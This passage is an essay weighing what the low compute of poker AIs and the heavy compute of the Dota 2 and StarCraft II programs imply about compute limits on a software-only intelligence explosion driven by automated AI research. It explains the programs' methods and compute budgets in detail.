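# What poker and esports AI imply about compute limits on a software-only takeoff

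## The question and the argument from games

Pluribus, a program that Facebook AI built with Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker after training on less than $150 worth of cloud computing (Facebook AI, 2019). In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions of the esports game Dota 2 after OpenAI had trained it for ten months on thousands of graphics processors. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in the esports game StarCraft II after training on a similar scale.

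Facebook's researchers took Pluribus as strong evidence that new approaches with modest resources can advance the frontier of AI research. At OpenAI, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) named scale as the key ingredient in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. These opposing lessons bear on whether AI systems that take over AI research could make large advances by insight alone, or would run short of the computing power needed for experiments.

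The scenario in dispute is a software-only takeoff, a self-reinforcing speed-up in which AI improves AI methods while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Much of the literature calls it a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) count network architectures, training methods, data and the tools that surround a model as software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought. Software improves when a model needs less compute (the amount of computation used) to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time required to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

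### How the loop would run

The loop starts with an automated AI researcher, an AI system that does the whole job of a human AI researcher, from choosing experiments to interpreting the results. The company that owns it can run many copies. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what might follow. In the simulation, 30 copies replace each human researcher and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so research labour rises 900-fold. The copies look for better methods, which let the same chips train a more capable model or run more copies. Either way, the company has more research labour for finding the next improvement.

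Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop need not speed up. If doubling a company's total research effort to date more than doubles its software efficiency, each further doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If efficiency less than doubles, each further doubling takes longer and the loop slows down, even with machines doing all the research. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not follow if returns diminish or some input runs short.

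The input that worries sceptics most is compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their case before disputing it. Researchers cannot work out from first principles which change to a model will help, so they have to train models and measure the results. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers would have to share the same machines. An advocate of the takeoff can answer that automated researchers would waste fewer trials. Sceptics accept this but reply that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from one trial, and that beyond it harder ideas require more trials.

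Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the training runs behind its released models. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the imbalance in actual computation is probably smaller than the imbalance in spending. Heavy spending also doesn't prove that the experiments were necessary, since a company with many chips and few researchers has good reason to experiment freely. Still, some forecasters expect experiments to keep using a large share of compute after research is automated. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario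 of rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 5–10% of its compute to run automated researchers and 35% for their experiments.

The disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. If the two are complements, like drivers and lorries, extra labour soon achieves nothing without more compute, and the takeoff fizzles out. If they are substitutes, designing and choosing experiments better can make up for running fewer of them.

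Advocates also point out that when methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic may reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for these near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This weakens the claim that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. It gives less support to a software-only takeoff, because total compute grew throughout those ten years, so there was no period of research on a fixed stock of chips.

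### Three uses of compute

Arguments from games often conflate three quantities. Final-run compute trains the one system that its makers report, like a student's weeks of revision before an exam. Experiment compute is used for the trials, failed runs and tests that lead to a method, like the earlier terms the student spent finding out which ways of studying work. Play-time compute (called thinking time in language models) is what the finished system uses while it plays or answers, like the student's thinking during the exam. A small final run doesn't show that experiment compute was small, just as a student who passes after one weekend of revision may have taken years to learn how to revise.

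The $150 for Pluribus covers the final run but not the experiments done to develop the program. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that this run took 12,400 core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour) and that the program used 28 cores in live play. These figures also leave out the experiments.

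The published record for OpenAI Five separates the quantities a little better. The whole ten-month run used about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations). When Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch with the finished code and settings, they used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth as much, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one. Much of the difference was compute used to learn what to build, which the smaller figure leaves out. The larger figure overstates the compute needed to train the final system about fivefold.

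For automated researchers, play-time compute is the compute they use to think. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among the researchers' thinking, experiments that test their ideas, and training runs that turn the results into a better model. Economists have not yet fully modelled that division. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves shortages of training and experiment compute to future work.

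### The argument from poker

Facebook's researchers were writing about human scientists with small budgets. Some experts had worried that large teams with millions of dollars of computing would come to dominate the field, and the researchers offered Pluribus as evidence to the contrary. To turn their result into an argument about takeoff, one has to add steps:

1. Researchers won at poker mainly through new ideas, which cut the compute required.
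2. Finding those ideas took little experiment compute.
3. AI research contains similar ideas that nobody has yet discovered.
4. Automated researchers could find them.

Therefore a fixed stock of compute need not bind.

Premise 1 has direct support from the makers. Facebook AI argues that each added player makes the game exponentially more complex, so the techniques behind earlier two-player programs would have failed at a six-player table even with 10,000 times the compute. The six-player program succeeded because it had a self-play method that used less compute and a new way of looking a few moves ahead.

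Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, and the low price of the final run does not support it. Libratus, the two-player program that Pluribus descends from, used around 15 million core hours, about 1,200 times as many as Pluribus. Whether those hours count as experiments on the way to Pluribus makes a large difference to premise 2. The human time also makes a large difference, since Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, had directed research on computer poker for more than 16 years. This helps the case for takeoff, because automated researchers would supply years of thought in bulk.

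An earlier debate about Go bears on the third premise. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength after three days of self-play, with a simpler design than its predecessors. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over sudden takeoffs, or "foom". Hanson discussed the evidence from Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference, but held that such large advances are rare and that most value comes from many small improvements made through detailed practice. On his view, Pluribus may be a real example of a large advance and still be a poor guide to the improvements that remain in AI research.

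### The opposite argument from Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The esports programs support an argument of the same shape:

1. Researchers won at Dota 2 and StarCraft II mainly by running known methods at much larger scale.
2. Learning how to do so took a great deal of experiment compute.
3. In AI research, too, the improvements that matter show themselves only at large scale.
4. Automated researchers could not get round this by thinking harder.

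Therefore a fixed stock of compute binds.

OpenAI Five fits premise 1 well. OpenAI used an existing learning algorithm and put its effort into scale and into tools for keeping one run going for months. It also fits premise 2, since each experiment cost so much that the team settled many details, some of them major, by habit or preliminary tests. AlphaStar fits less well because it relied on new ideas as well as large compute. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a combination of new and existing techniques, including a league of agents that train against one another's weaknesses. The team trained twelve such agents for 44 days, each on 32 specialised chips.

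Premise 4 is the hardest to infer from the games. When a team won by scaling up, there may still have been a method that needed less compute, which the team did not find or did not need. Berner and colleagues limit their forecast that scaling will matter even more to "current methods", and a software-only takeoff would depend on discovering other methods.

The esports argument is also harder to establish, because it requires every low-compute route to better AI to be closed, whereas the poker argument requires only one to be open. Forethought emphasizes this difference, arguing that researchers could extrapolate from small trials, design better ones, improve the tools around a model or generate better data, and would pick whichever route compute limited least. But a takeoff requires a long run of improvements, each arriving faster than the last. If the open route led to only one advance like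 Pluribus, progress would jump and then return to its old pace.

The next two sections test premise 1 of each argument against the programs' records. *What it cost to find the methods* covers premise 2. *How far games can stand for AI research* and *Whether better methods show themselves in small experiments* cover premise 3, and *What automated AI research has achieved so far* covers premise 4. *Economic models of research with fixed computing power* covers the step from the premises to each conclusion.

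### What it would mean for compute to bind

The word "bind" in both conclusions can mean that a shortage of compute stops progress, slows it or caps its speed. Stopping progress is the least likely of these, because a fixed stock of chips still allows a steady number of experiments each month, and some of them will succeed.

The sceptic in Forethought's dialogue predicts that progress will slow. Once automated researchers make the best possible use of every trial, the number of trials stays level while each new idea requires more of them, so the pace declines, however fast it had become. A cap is a different limit, a maximum pace that no number of researchers can exceed, however clever they are. If AI research resembled American manufacturing in this respect, the cap would be about six times the present pace. Forethought thinks the cap is much higher, and that compute may well not hold back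 a takeoff until its late stages.

Either kind of limit still allows a great deal of change. With compute for experiments held constant, Forethought's simulation gives a probability of about 60% that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These estimates assume that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing compute, which rules out a hard cap.

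The two sides' probability estimates for the same event are closer than their conclusions suggest. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year on unchanged hardware. Epoch AI, a research group whose essay on software progress leans towards strong compute bottlenecks, gives about 15% for a gain of that size, and expects automated research to speed up progress in any case.

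## How poker was won with little computing power

The premise of the poker argument is that researchers won mainly through new ideas, which reduced the compute required. Three programs serve as test cases. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, beat a group of professionals at two-player poker in late 2016. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon, beat four specialists in two-player poker in January 2017. Pluribus won at a six-player table in 2019.

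All three played no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up over four rounds of betting. "No limit" means that players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers measure skill in thousandths of a big blind won per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. Professionals aim to win at least 50 of these units per hand, according to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues in *DeepStack* (2017). A player who folded every two-player hand would lose 750 per hand.

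Before Libratus and Pluribus, the field relied on scale. Noam Brown, who built both programs with Tuomas Sandholm, recalls in his 2026 Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs* that the annual contest between research groups' programs turned into a competition to scale up models. Each year's improvement came from larger models trained for longer on more data, according to *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, TwinMind's machine-written summary of a TED talk by Brown. In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon group's program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match against four top professionals by 91 units a hand.

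### A smaller version of the game

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in their paper on the poker program Libratus, note that no computer could go through them all even once. Poker researchers therefore build a smaller game that keeps the strategic character of the real one. They reduce the number of bet sizes, for example by treating a $101 bet as a $100 bet. They also group similar hands, so the program plays a king-high flush and a queen-high flush the same way. Libratus kept every hand distinct in the first two rounds. It sorted the 55 million possible hands of the third round into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion of the fourth into 1.25 million.

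Grouping loses information, which a good opponent can exploit. If a program has prepared only for bets of $100 and $200, it must treat a $150 bet as one or the other, and its response will be wrong either way. Moravčík and colleagues report that four leading programs of this type would each lose more than 3,000 units a hand to a simple algorithm that looks for mistakes, four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

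### Learning from regret

The program learns the smaller game by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, it goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned. For each action, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual mix of actions did.

The program then uses the regrets to set its probabilities for the next hand. Pluribus ignored actions with negative regret and shared the probability among the others in proportion to their regrets (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Suppose the regrets are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding. The positive regrets add up to 40, so the program raises with probability 30/40, or 75%, calls with probability 25% and never folds.

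Suppose that in the next simulated hand, raising would lose 20 chips, calling would win 20 and folding would lose 10. The mixture earns 0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × 20 = −10 on average. Raising did 10 chips worse than the mixture, so its regret falls to 20. Calling did 30 better, so its regret rises to 40. Folding did as well as the mixture, so its regret stays at −20. The next time this situation comes up, the program will raise a third of the time and call two-thirds of the time.

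In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. The finished strategy for the smaller game is called the blueprint.

Much of this learning is wasted on plainly bad actions. Libratus skipped most of them once their regret had fallen far enough, which made learning about three times as fast and allowed a more detailed version of the smaller game.

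### Re-solving the hand during play

A blueprint covers every situation roughly. A program can improve on it by working out a particular situation in detail when it arises, as chess programs do. This is harder in poker, because the best way to play one part of a hand depends on what would have happened in other parts.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains the difficulty with a coin game. The first player sees how a coin has landed and may sell it or play on. Selling heads earns 50 cents, and selling tails costs 50 cents. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. The second player should guess tails three times in four. Playing on then earns the first player an average of 50 cents with heads and loses 50 cents with tails, the same as selling.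 If the sale prices are swapped, so that tails earns 50 cents and heads costs 50, the second player should guess heads three times in four, even though the rules and stakes of the guessing are the same.

Libratus allowed for the rest of the game in four steps:

1. When a hand reaches the third betting round, it builds a new model of the remainder, in which it does not group any cards.
2. For each hand that the opponent might hold, it looks up in the blueprint how much that hand should earn from this point on.
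3. It solves a modified game in which the opponent first chooses whether to take that amount and leave or to play on.
4. If the opponent then makes a bet that the model lacks, it adds that exact bet and solves again.

The option to leave ties the new strategy to the blueprint. A strategy that lost too much to some of the opponent's hands would do badly in the modified game, because an opponent with those hands would always play on instead of leaving. Brown and Sandholm call the procedure nested subgame solving, since each new solution is nested inside the previous one.

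A small model was enough to start from because re-solving needs good estimates of what hands are worth, and a blueprint can supply those even when its strategy is weak. In the paper on subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm tried a model only 0.02% the size of a two-round version of poker. The strategy it produced for the first player would lose 112 units a hand to an ideal opponent, but its estimate of the second player's advantage was 35 units a hand, close to the true figure of about 37. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it would lose on average to an ideal opponent than perfect play would. Brown and Sandholm also prove that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, the exploitability after re-solving is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to the re-solved parts could achieve.

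They also found that in a small poker game, a program that rounded an opponent's unfamiliar bets to the nearest familiar size had an exploitability of 1,465 units, compared with 119 units for one that used nested re-solving.

### What re-solving added to Libratus

Brown and Sandholm ran an ablation on Libratus, adding or removing parts to find out which ones mattered. The opponent was Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which won the 2016 annual contest. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

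| Version of Libratus | Units won per hand against Baby Tartanian8 |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with rare actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested re-solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested re-solving | 63 ± 28 |

The results did not show whether the blueprint alone was stronger or weaker than the previous champion, Baby Tartanian8, even though Libratus used 15 million core hours. Removing rarely used actions may have helped a little, but it also makes a program more predictable, and the full Libratus did not do this in the last two rounds. The clear improvement came from re-solving. Most of that gain appeared even when Libratus used only bet sizes that its opponent knew, so it came mainly from finer play rather than surprising bets. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two best programs by 12 and 24 units.

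Re-solving also took far less computing than training. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus used 1,400 cores in live play. Even if those cores had run day and night for the whole 20-day match, they would have used about 670,000 core hours, less than a twentieth of the 15 million used for training.

A match between two programs can hide weaknesses because neither program searches for them. Moravčík and colleagues cite two contest programs, Act1 and Slumbot, that finished within 20 units of each other in direct play. An algorithm that searches for mistakes won about 1,300 units a hand more from Slumbot than from Act1. Re-solving mainly removes exploitable mistakes, so it may well have helped more against people than the ablation suggests.

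In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading human specialists in the two-player game, who competed for a $200,000 prize pool. It won by 147 units a hand and beat each of them individually. If the hands were independent, luck would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 tries. Libratus also improved its blueprint overnight by computing responses to three of the bet sizes that the humans had used most and that its own model covered worst. The ablation does not cover this module, so its contribution to the 147 units is unknown.

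### DeepStack

DeepStack went further than Libratus and had no blueprint. It re-solved the game every time it had to act, from the first bet onwards. Between decisions it stored only how likely it was to hold each possible hand, given its own past actions, and a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each possible hand.

Solving poker from the first bet to the last is impossible in practice, so DeepStack looked only a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each hand would be worth from there. This cut the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes reduced it to about 10⁷, which a single consumer graphics card could solve in under five seconds.

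The network took far more computing to prepare. The researchers generated and solved 10 million random situations from the third betting round, which took more than 175 core years, or about 1.5 million core hours. That is roughly a tenth of the computing used for Libratus and over 120 times as much as was used to train Pluribus. A further million situations from the second round took half a year on a graphics processor.

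DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 486 ± 40 thousandths of a big blind a hand. Eleven of the players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The algorithm that had beaten the earlier programs by finding their mistakes lost to DeepStack by at least 350 thousandths of a big blind a hand.

DeepStack's margin looks much larger than Libratus's, but its opponents were weaker. Brown and Sandholm object that the professionals DeepStack played did not specialise in the two-player game, and that its makers never showed it beating the best earlier programs. DeepStack is still useful as a second case, because a separate group working at the same time arrived at nearly the same method and also beat professionals without a scaled-up blueprint.

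### Looking a few moves ahead with six players

Libratus always re-solved to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm think that doing this from the second betting round would probably be infeasible with more than three players. DeepStack's method would have required solving huge numbers of six-player situations in advance.

A chess program deals with this problem by looking a few moves ahead and giving each position it reaches a fixed value. Brown and Sandholm (2019), the paper on Pluribus, uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show how this fails when information is hidden. The first player chooses in secret, then the second player chooses. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes the second will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who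 notices will always play paper and win every time.

At the point where Pluribus's search stops, each player chooses among four ways of playing out the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan scores badly because opponents can switch to whichever continuation hurts it most. Pluribus therefore settles on a balanced plan without computing the rest of the hand. It also works out how it would play every pair of cards it might be holding before it acts, so its bets reveal little about which pair it has.

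Brown and Sandholm estimate that looking only a few moves ahead reduced the compute and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. They give much smaller estimates for two changes to the learning rule:

- **Weighting later hands more heavily.** This sped up learning about threefold. Under the ordinary rule, the first round of random play still carries 1% of the weight after 100 rounds. Under the new rule it carries about 0.02%.
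- **Skipping bad actions more cheaply.** Pluribus ignored actions with very negative regret in 95% of rounds, except on the last betting round or where the action ended the hand. Changes to how it did this sped up learning about twofold.

None of these figures comes from an ablation, because luck plays so large a part in poker that the researchers thought it would be too expensive to measure each change against humans. The 100,000-fold estimate also wasn't checked against a real program, because nobody built a six-player program that searched to the end of every hand.

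Brown and Sandholm put the cost of Pluribus's training run, which took 12,400 core hours over eight days on one 64-core server, at about $144. Changes to the learning rule explain only part of that low cost, because without their combined sixfold saving the run would still have cost less than $900. The larger reason is that the blueprint could be very coarse. Pluribus sorted hands into only 200 groups in each round after the first, while Libratus had used more than a million in each of the last two rounds. Such a coarse blueprint would have been a poor guide to a whole hand, but Pluribus followed it only in the first round and searched for a better strategy after that. The search also needed little computing power, running on two processors and averaging 20 seconds a hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

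Pluribus played two matches of 10,000 hands each. In one, it played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13, and won by 48 units a hand with a standard error of 25. In the other, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional, either Darren Elias or Chris Ferguson, and won by 32 units a hand with a standard error of 15. Both figures come from a method that removes much of the luck of the cards.

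These results are less decisive than the one for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which gave a 2.8% probability of a result this good by chance in the first match and 1.4% in the second. A two-sided 95% interval for the first match would run from about −1 to 97, which just includes zero. The lead of 25 units against Ferguson alone was not statistically significant. But Pluribus came out ahead in two separate matches, so luck is unlikely to explain both results.

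### Brown's 100,000-fold comparison

Brown has since said, based on this work, that 20 seconds of computation during a hand of poker improved a program as much as scaling up its model 100,000-fold. The chart in his Stanford lecture on scaling in a "medium-sized poker game" comes from the 2017 paper on subgame solving. Its experiments used three reduced versions of poker, small enough for Brown and Sandholm to calculate exploitability exactly. In each, they compared blueprints with more and fewer groups of hands, then tried re-solving from the smallest blueprint. Lower figures are better.

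| Game | Blueprint with 200 groups | Largest blueprint | Re-solving from the 200-group blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two betting rounds, small | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 groups) | 10.2 |
| Two betting rounds, large | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 groups) | 49.3 |
| Three betting rounds | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 groups) | 116.8 |

In the three-round game, a blueprint with 100 times as many groups had about half the exploitability. Re-solving from the smallest blueprint cut exploitability to about a sixth. If each further hundredfold increase also halved exploitability, a blueprint would need roughly 150,000 times as many groups to match re-solving. Brown's figure appears to come from extending the trend this way.

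The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, since the largest blueprint had only 100 times as many groups as the smallest. The third round of this game has about 55 million distinct hands, some 276,000 times the 200 groups in the smallest blueprint. A blueprint with that many groups would treat every hand separately and have hardly any exploitability, so exploitability must fall faster than the trend somewhere before that point. The true equivalent is therefore probably lower than 150,000, though it could still be in the tens of thousands.

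The two-round games give a much smaller estimate, without extrapolation. In both, re-solving from 200 groups did slightly worse than a blueprint with 150 times as many groups, so re-solving was worth about a 100-fold increase in the number of groups. That number is only a rough guide to training compute, and the measurements do not include thinking times. Three games are too few to establish a pattern, but re-solving helped most in the largest of them, and full no-limit hold'em is far larger still. Brown's number is best read as an estimate for one game of moderate size.

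### Where the compute went

The main savings in all three programs came from concentrating compute on the situations most likely to matter. A blueprint spreads compute over every situation that might arise, but almost none of them ever do. Libratus, for example, played 120,000 hands of a game with 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Re-solving focuses compute on the hand being played, and skipping bad actions reduces the compute used on poor moves during training. Libratus's overnight repairs directed compute at the bets its opponents were actually making.

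The first premise of the poker argument therefore holds. Pluribus became possible mainly because a new method cut the compute needed. Libratus is less clear-cut because it combined the new method with a very large training run. Even so, in the ablation, the training run alone only matched the previous champion.

The idea made better use of compute but did not remove the need for it. In the three-round game, re-solving from a blueprint with 100 times as many groups reduced exploitability from 117 to 73. Brown and Sandholm also expected that Pluribus would have played better if they had used more memory and computation to give it a finer blueprint.

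Poker was well suited to this kind of saving. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out with little computation what would have happened if it had acted differently, and a single hand is small enough to solve in seconds. In a 2023 interview with the AI company Imbue, Brown said that the ways of using extra compute during play in poker and Go had always been "relatively domain specific". He thought a general method would make much more possible, but nobody had yet found one for language models. Language models have since gained the ability to use extra compute to think before answering.

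## How Dota 2 and StarCraft II were won with large amounts of computing power

The esports argument assumes that researchers won at Dota 2 and StarCraft II mainly by running known methods at much larger scale. OpenAI had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms for Dota 2, but after beating the world champions in April 2019 it wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". DeepMind's published tests of AlphaStar give this assumption more mixed support.

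Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. StarCraft II is usually played by two people, who gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. Both games run in real time, and players see only part of what the other side is doing.

### Why poker's methods do not carry over

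A poker hand involves a handful of decisions, and a game of Go takes about 150 moves. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game of Dota 2, each time choosing among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. In StarCraft II, a player can order any group of units to take any of several hundred actions almost anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that this gives about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

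The poker programs were trained by learning from regret, which requires knowing what every other action would have earned. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe this as one difference between their method and those behind the Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs. A poker program can work out the alternatives with little computation because the rules are short. A Dota 2 program would have to run the game forward from the moment of each decision, once for every alternative, using rules that fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

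Re-solving the rest of the game during play fails for a similar reason. Pluribus could take many seconds over a hand, whereas OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, usually with thousands of decisions still to come. There is also no obvious way to group similar situations in advance, as poker researchers group similar hands, because about 16,000 numbers describe each moment of play.

The remaining option is to play whole games and make the actions that worked more likely. This is inefficient because each game gives only one result for judging thousands of decisions.

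### How OpenAI trained OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, dated from 2017. One neural network with about 159 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) controlled all five heroes, with a separate copy for each. Training ran as a loop:

1. Up to 172,800 processor cores ran games, 80% of them between copies of the current network and 20% against earlier versions.
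2. Up to 1,440 graphics processors ran the network to choose the actions in those games.
3. After about 30 seconds of play, the game machines sent a record to a second pool of up to 1,536 graphics processors.
4. The second pool adjusted the parameters so that actions which had turned out better than expected became more likely.
5. About once a minute, the first pool switched to the updated network.

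The researchers also built some of their own knowledge of the game into the program's reward, which they fixed at the start. The reward covered gathering resources and keeping heroes alive as well as winning.

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019, and Dota 2 changed several times during the run. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so the researchers altered the network in ways that left its play the same at first, for example by giving each new input a weight of zero, and then continued training. They did this more than twenty times and called it surgery. OpenAI Five had accumulated about 45,000 years of self-play by the time it played the champions.

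### What more compute bought

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two games against strong human teams at The International, the main annual Dota 2 tournament. OpenAI then kept training the program until it had used eight times as much compute. The new version beat the August version in 99.9% of games.

The comparison was not controlled, because the team changed more than the amount of compute. Days after the tournament, it enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, which is also a form of scale. Over the following months, it gave the network new information about the game and control over an action that hand-written rules had handled before. OpenAI credits the extra compute for the improvement and is probably right about most of it, but nobody measured how much each change contributed.

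The controlled evidence concerns batch size, the amount of play the system learns from in one update. Berner and colleagues ran week-long experiments at a small scale. With batches eight times as large, and about eight times the machines, training reached a given level of skill about 2.5 times as fast, so it used roughly three times as much compute in total. The extra machines mainly saved time, and the researchers estimated that a two-month run would have taken five months or longer without them. They also found that larger batches helped more as skill rose, so the extra compute required may have shrunk later in training, but they did not have enough compute to test this. Still, some of OpenAI Five's total compute was used to finish sooner.

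The same experiments ran into problems with data quality that more machines would not have fixed. At first the game machines played a whole game before sending any data, so the records arrived hours old, and updates based on them were often useless or harmful. Even a few minutes' delay slowed training considerably. Learning from each record two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of training. Berner and colleagues concluded that "high quality data matters even more than compute consumed", at least early in training.

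The premise holds for OpenAI Five in that a known algorithm won once the team had scaled it up. But doing so took a good deal of know-how, and OpenAI described achieving and using that scale as the bulk of its research effort.

### What OpenAI Five won

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. Two games are a small sample, but the program had also won all ten of its listed games against three other professional teams since October. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and its 42 losses were to 29 teams. The human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of the program's wins. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

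The program won at a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and no items that let a player control several units at once. It used hand-written rules to choose which items to buy.

OpenAI had tried to train its program on more heroes. In a short experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than training with 17. But after several weeks of full-scale training with up to 25, the program played the added heroes only about as well as the top 5% of human players, and OpenAI went back to 17 for the final. It thought the problem could be solved, but had not worked out whether the cause was network size, the choice of opponents or too little training.

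### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

AlphaStar could not rely on chance to discover good strategies. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft pays off only after a long and exact series of steps, and any clumsy attempt makes its play worse, so it is very unlikely to find out that aircraft are useful. Vinyals and colleagues got round this with records of human games:

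1. **Imitation.** The network learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. This alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** Training continued from there, with a reward for winning. In some games the program also earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, and it paid a penalty for drifting too far from the imitated style.
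3. **A league of opponents.** A program that plays only against itself can go round in circles, learning a strategy that beats its last one but loses to an older one. AlphaStar's three main agents also played against saved copies of past agents, and met those they found hardest more often. Nine other agents, called exploiters, searched for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and the main agents then had to learn to beat them.

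AlphaStar's twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training a similar league with far less computation, reports that AlphaStar used 3,072 cores on specialised chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores.

DeepMind did not publish a total for self-play, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, and a step averaged about 0.37 seconds of game time. Over 44 days that comes to about 2,200 years of play per agent, or half that if the 50,000 figure counts each record twice, since the system used each one twice. The total for all twelve agents is between 13,000 and 27,000 years.

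Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaStar took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the most of any 2019 system in its database. OpenAI Five ranks second. GPT-2, from the same year, used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### What AlphaStar won

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on StarCraft II's official online ranking system under anonymous accounts. In the final evaluation, it played 30 games with each of the three races (factions with different units and buildings), winning 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its respective ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 placed it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

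Reaching Grandmaster rank is easier than beating the world champion. Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the project team, had a rating of 6,334, calculated the same way, which was higher than AlphaStar's with any race. The online games also did not test whether someone who played the program repeatedly could learn to beat it. In December 2018 an earlier version had won all ten games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, but it played only one race on one map and did not have human players' limited view of the map. A prototype with a limited view then lost to Komincz.

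DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls its program the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any game restrictions. The program ranked below the best StarCraft II players, but it played the complete game. OpenAI Five beat the best Dota 2 players at only part of theirs. AlphaStar could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, and its peak action rates were well below those of human players.

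### How much AlphaStar's ideas contributed

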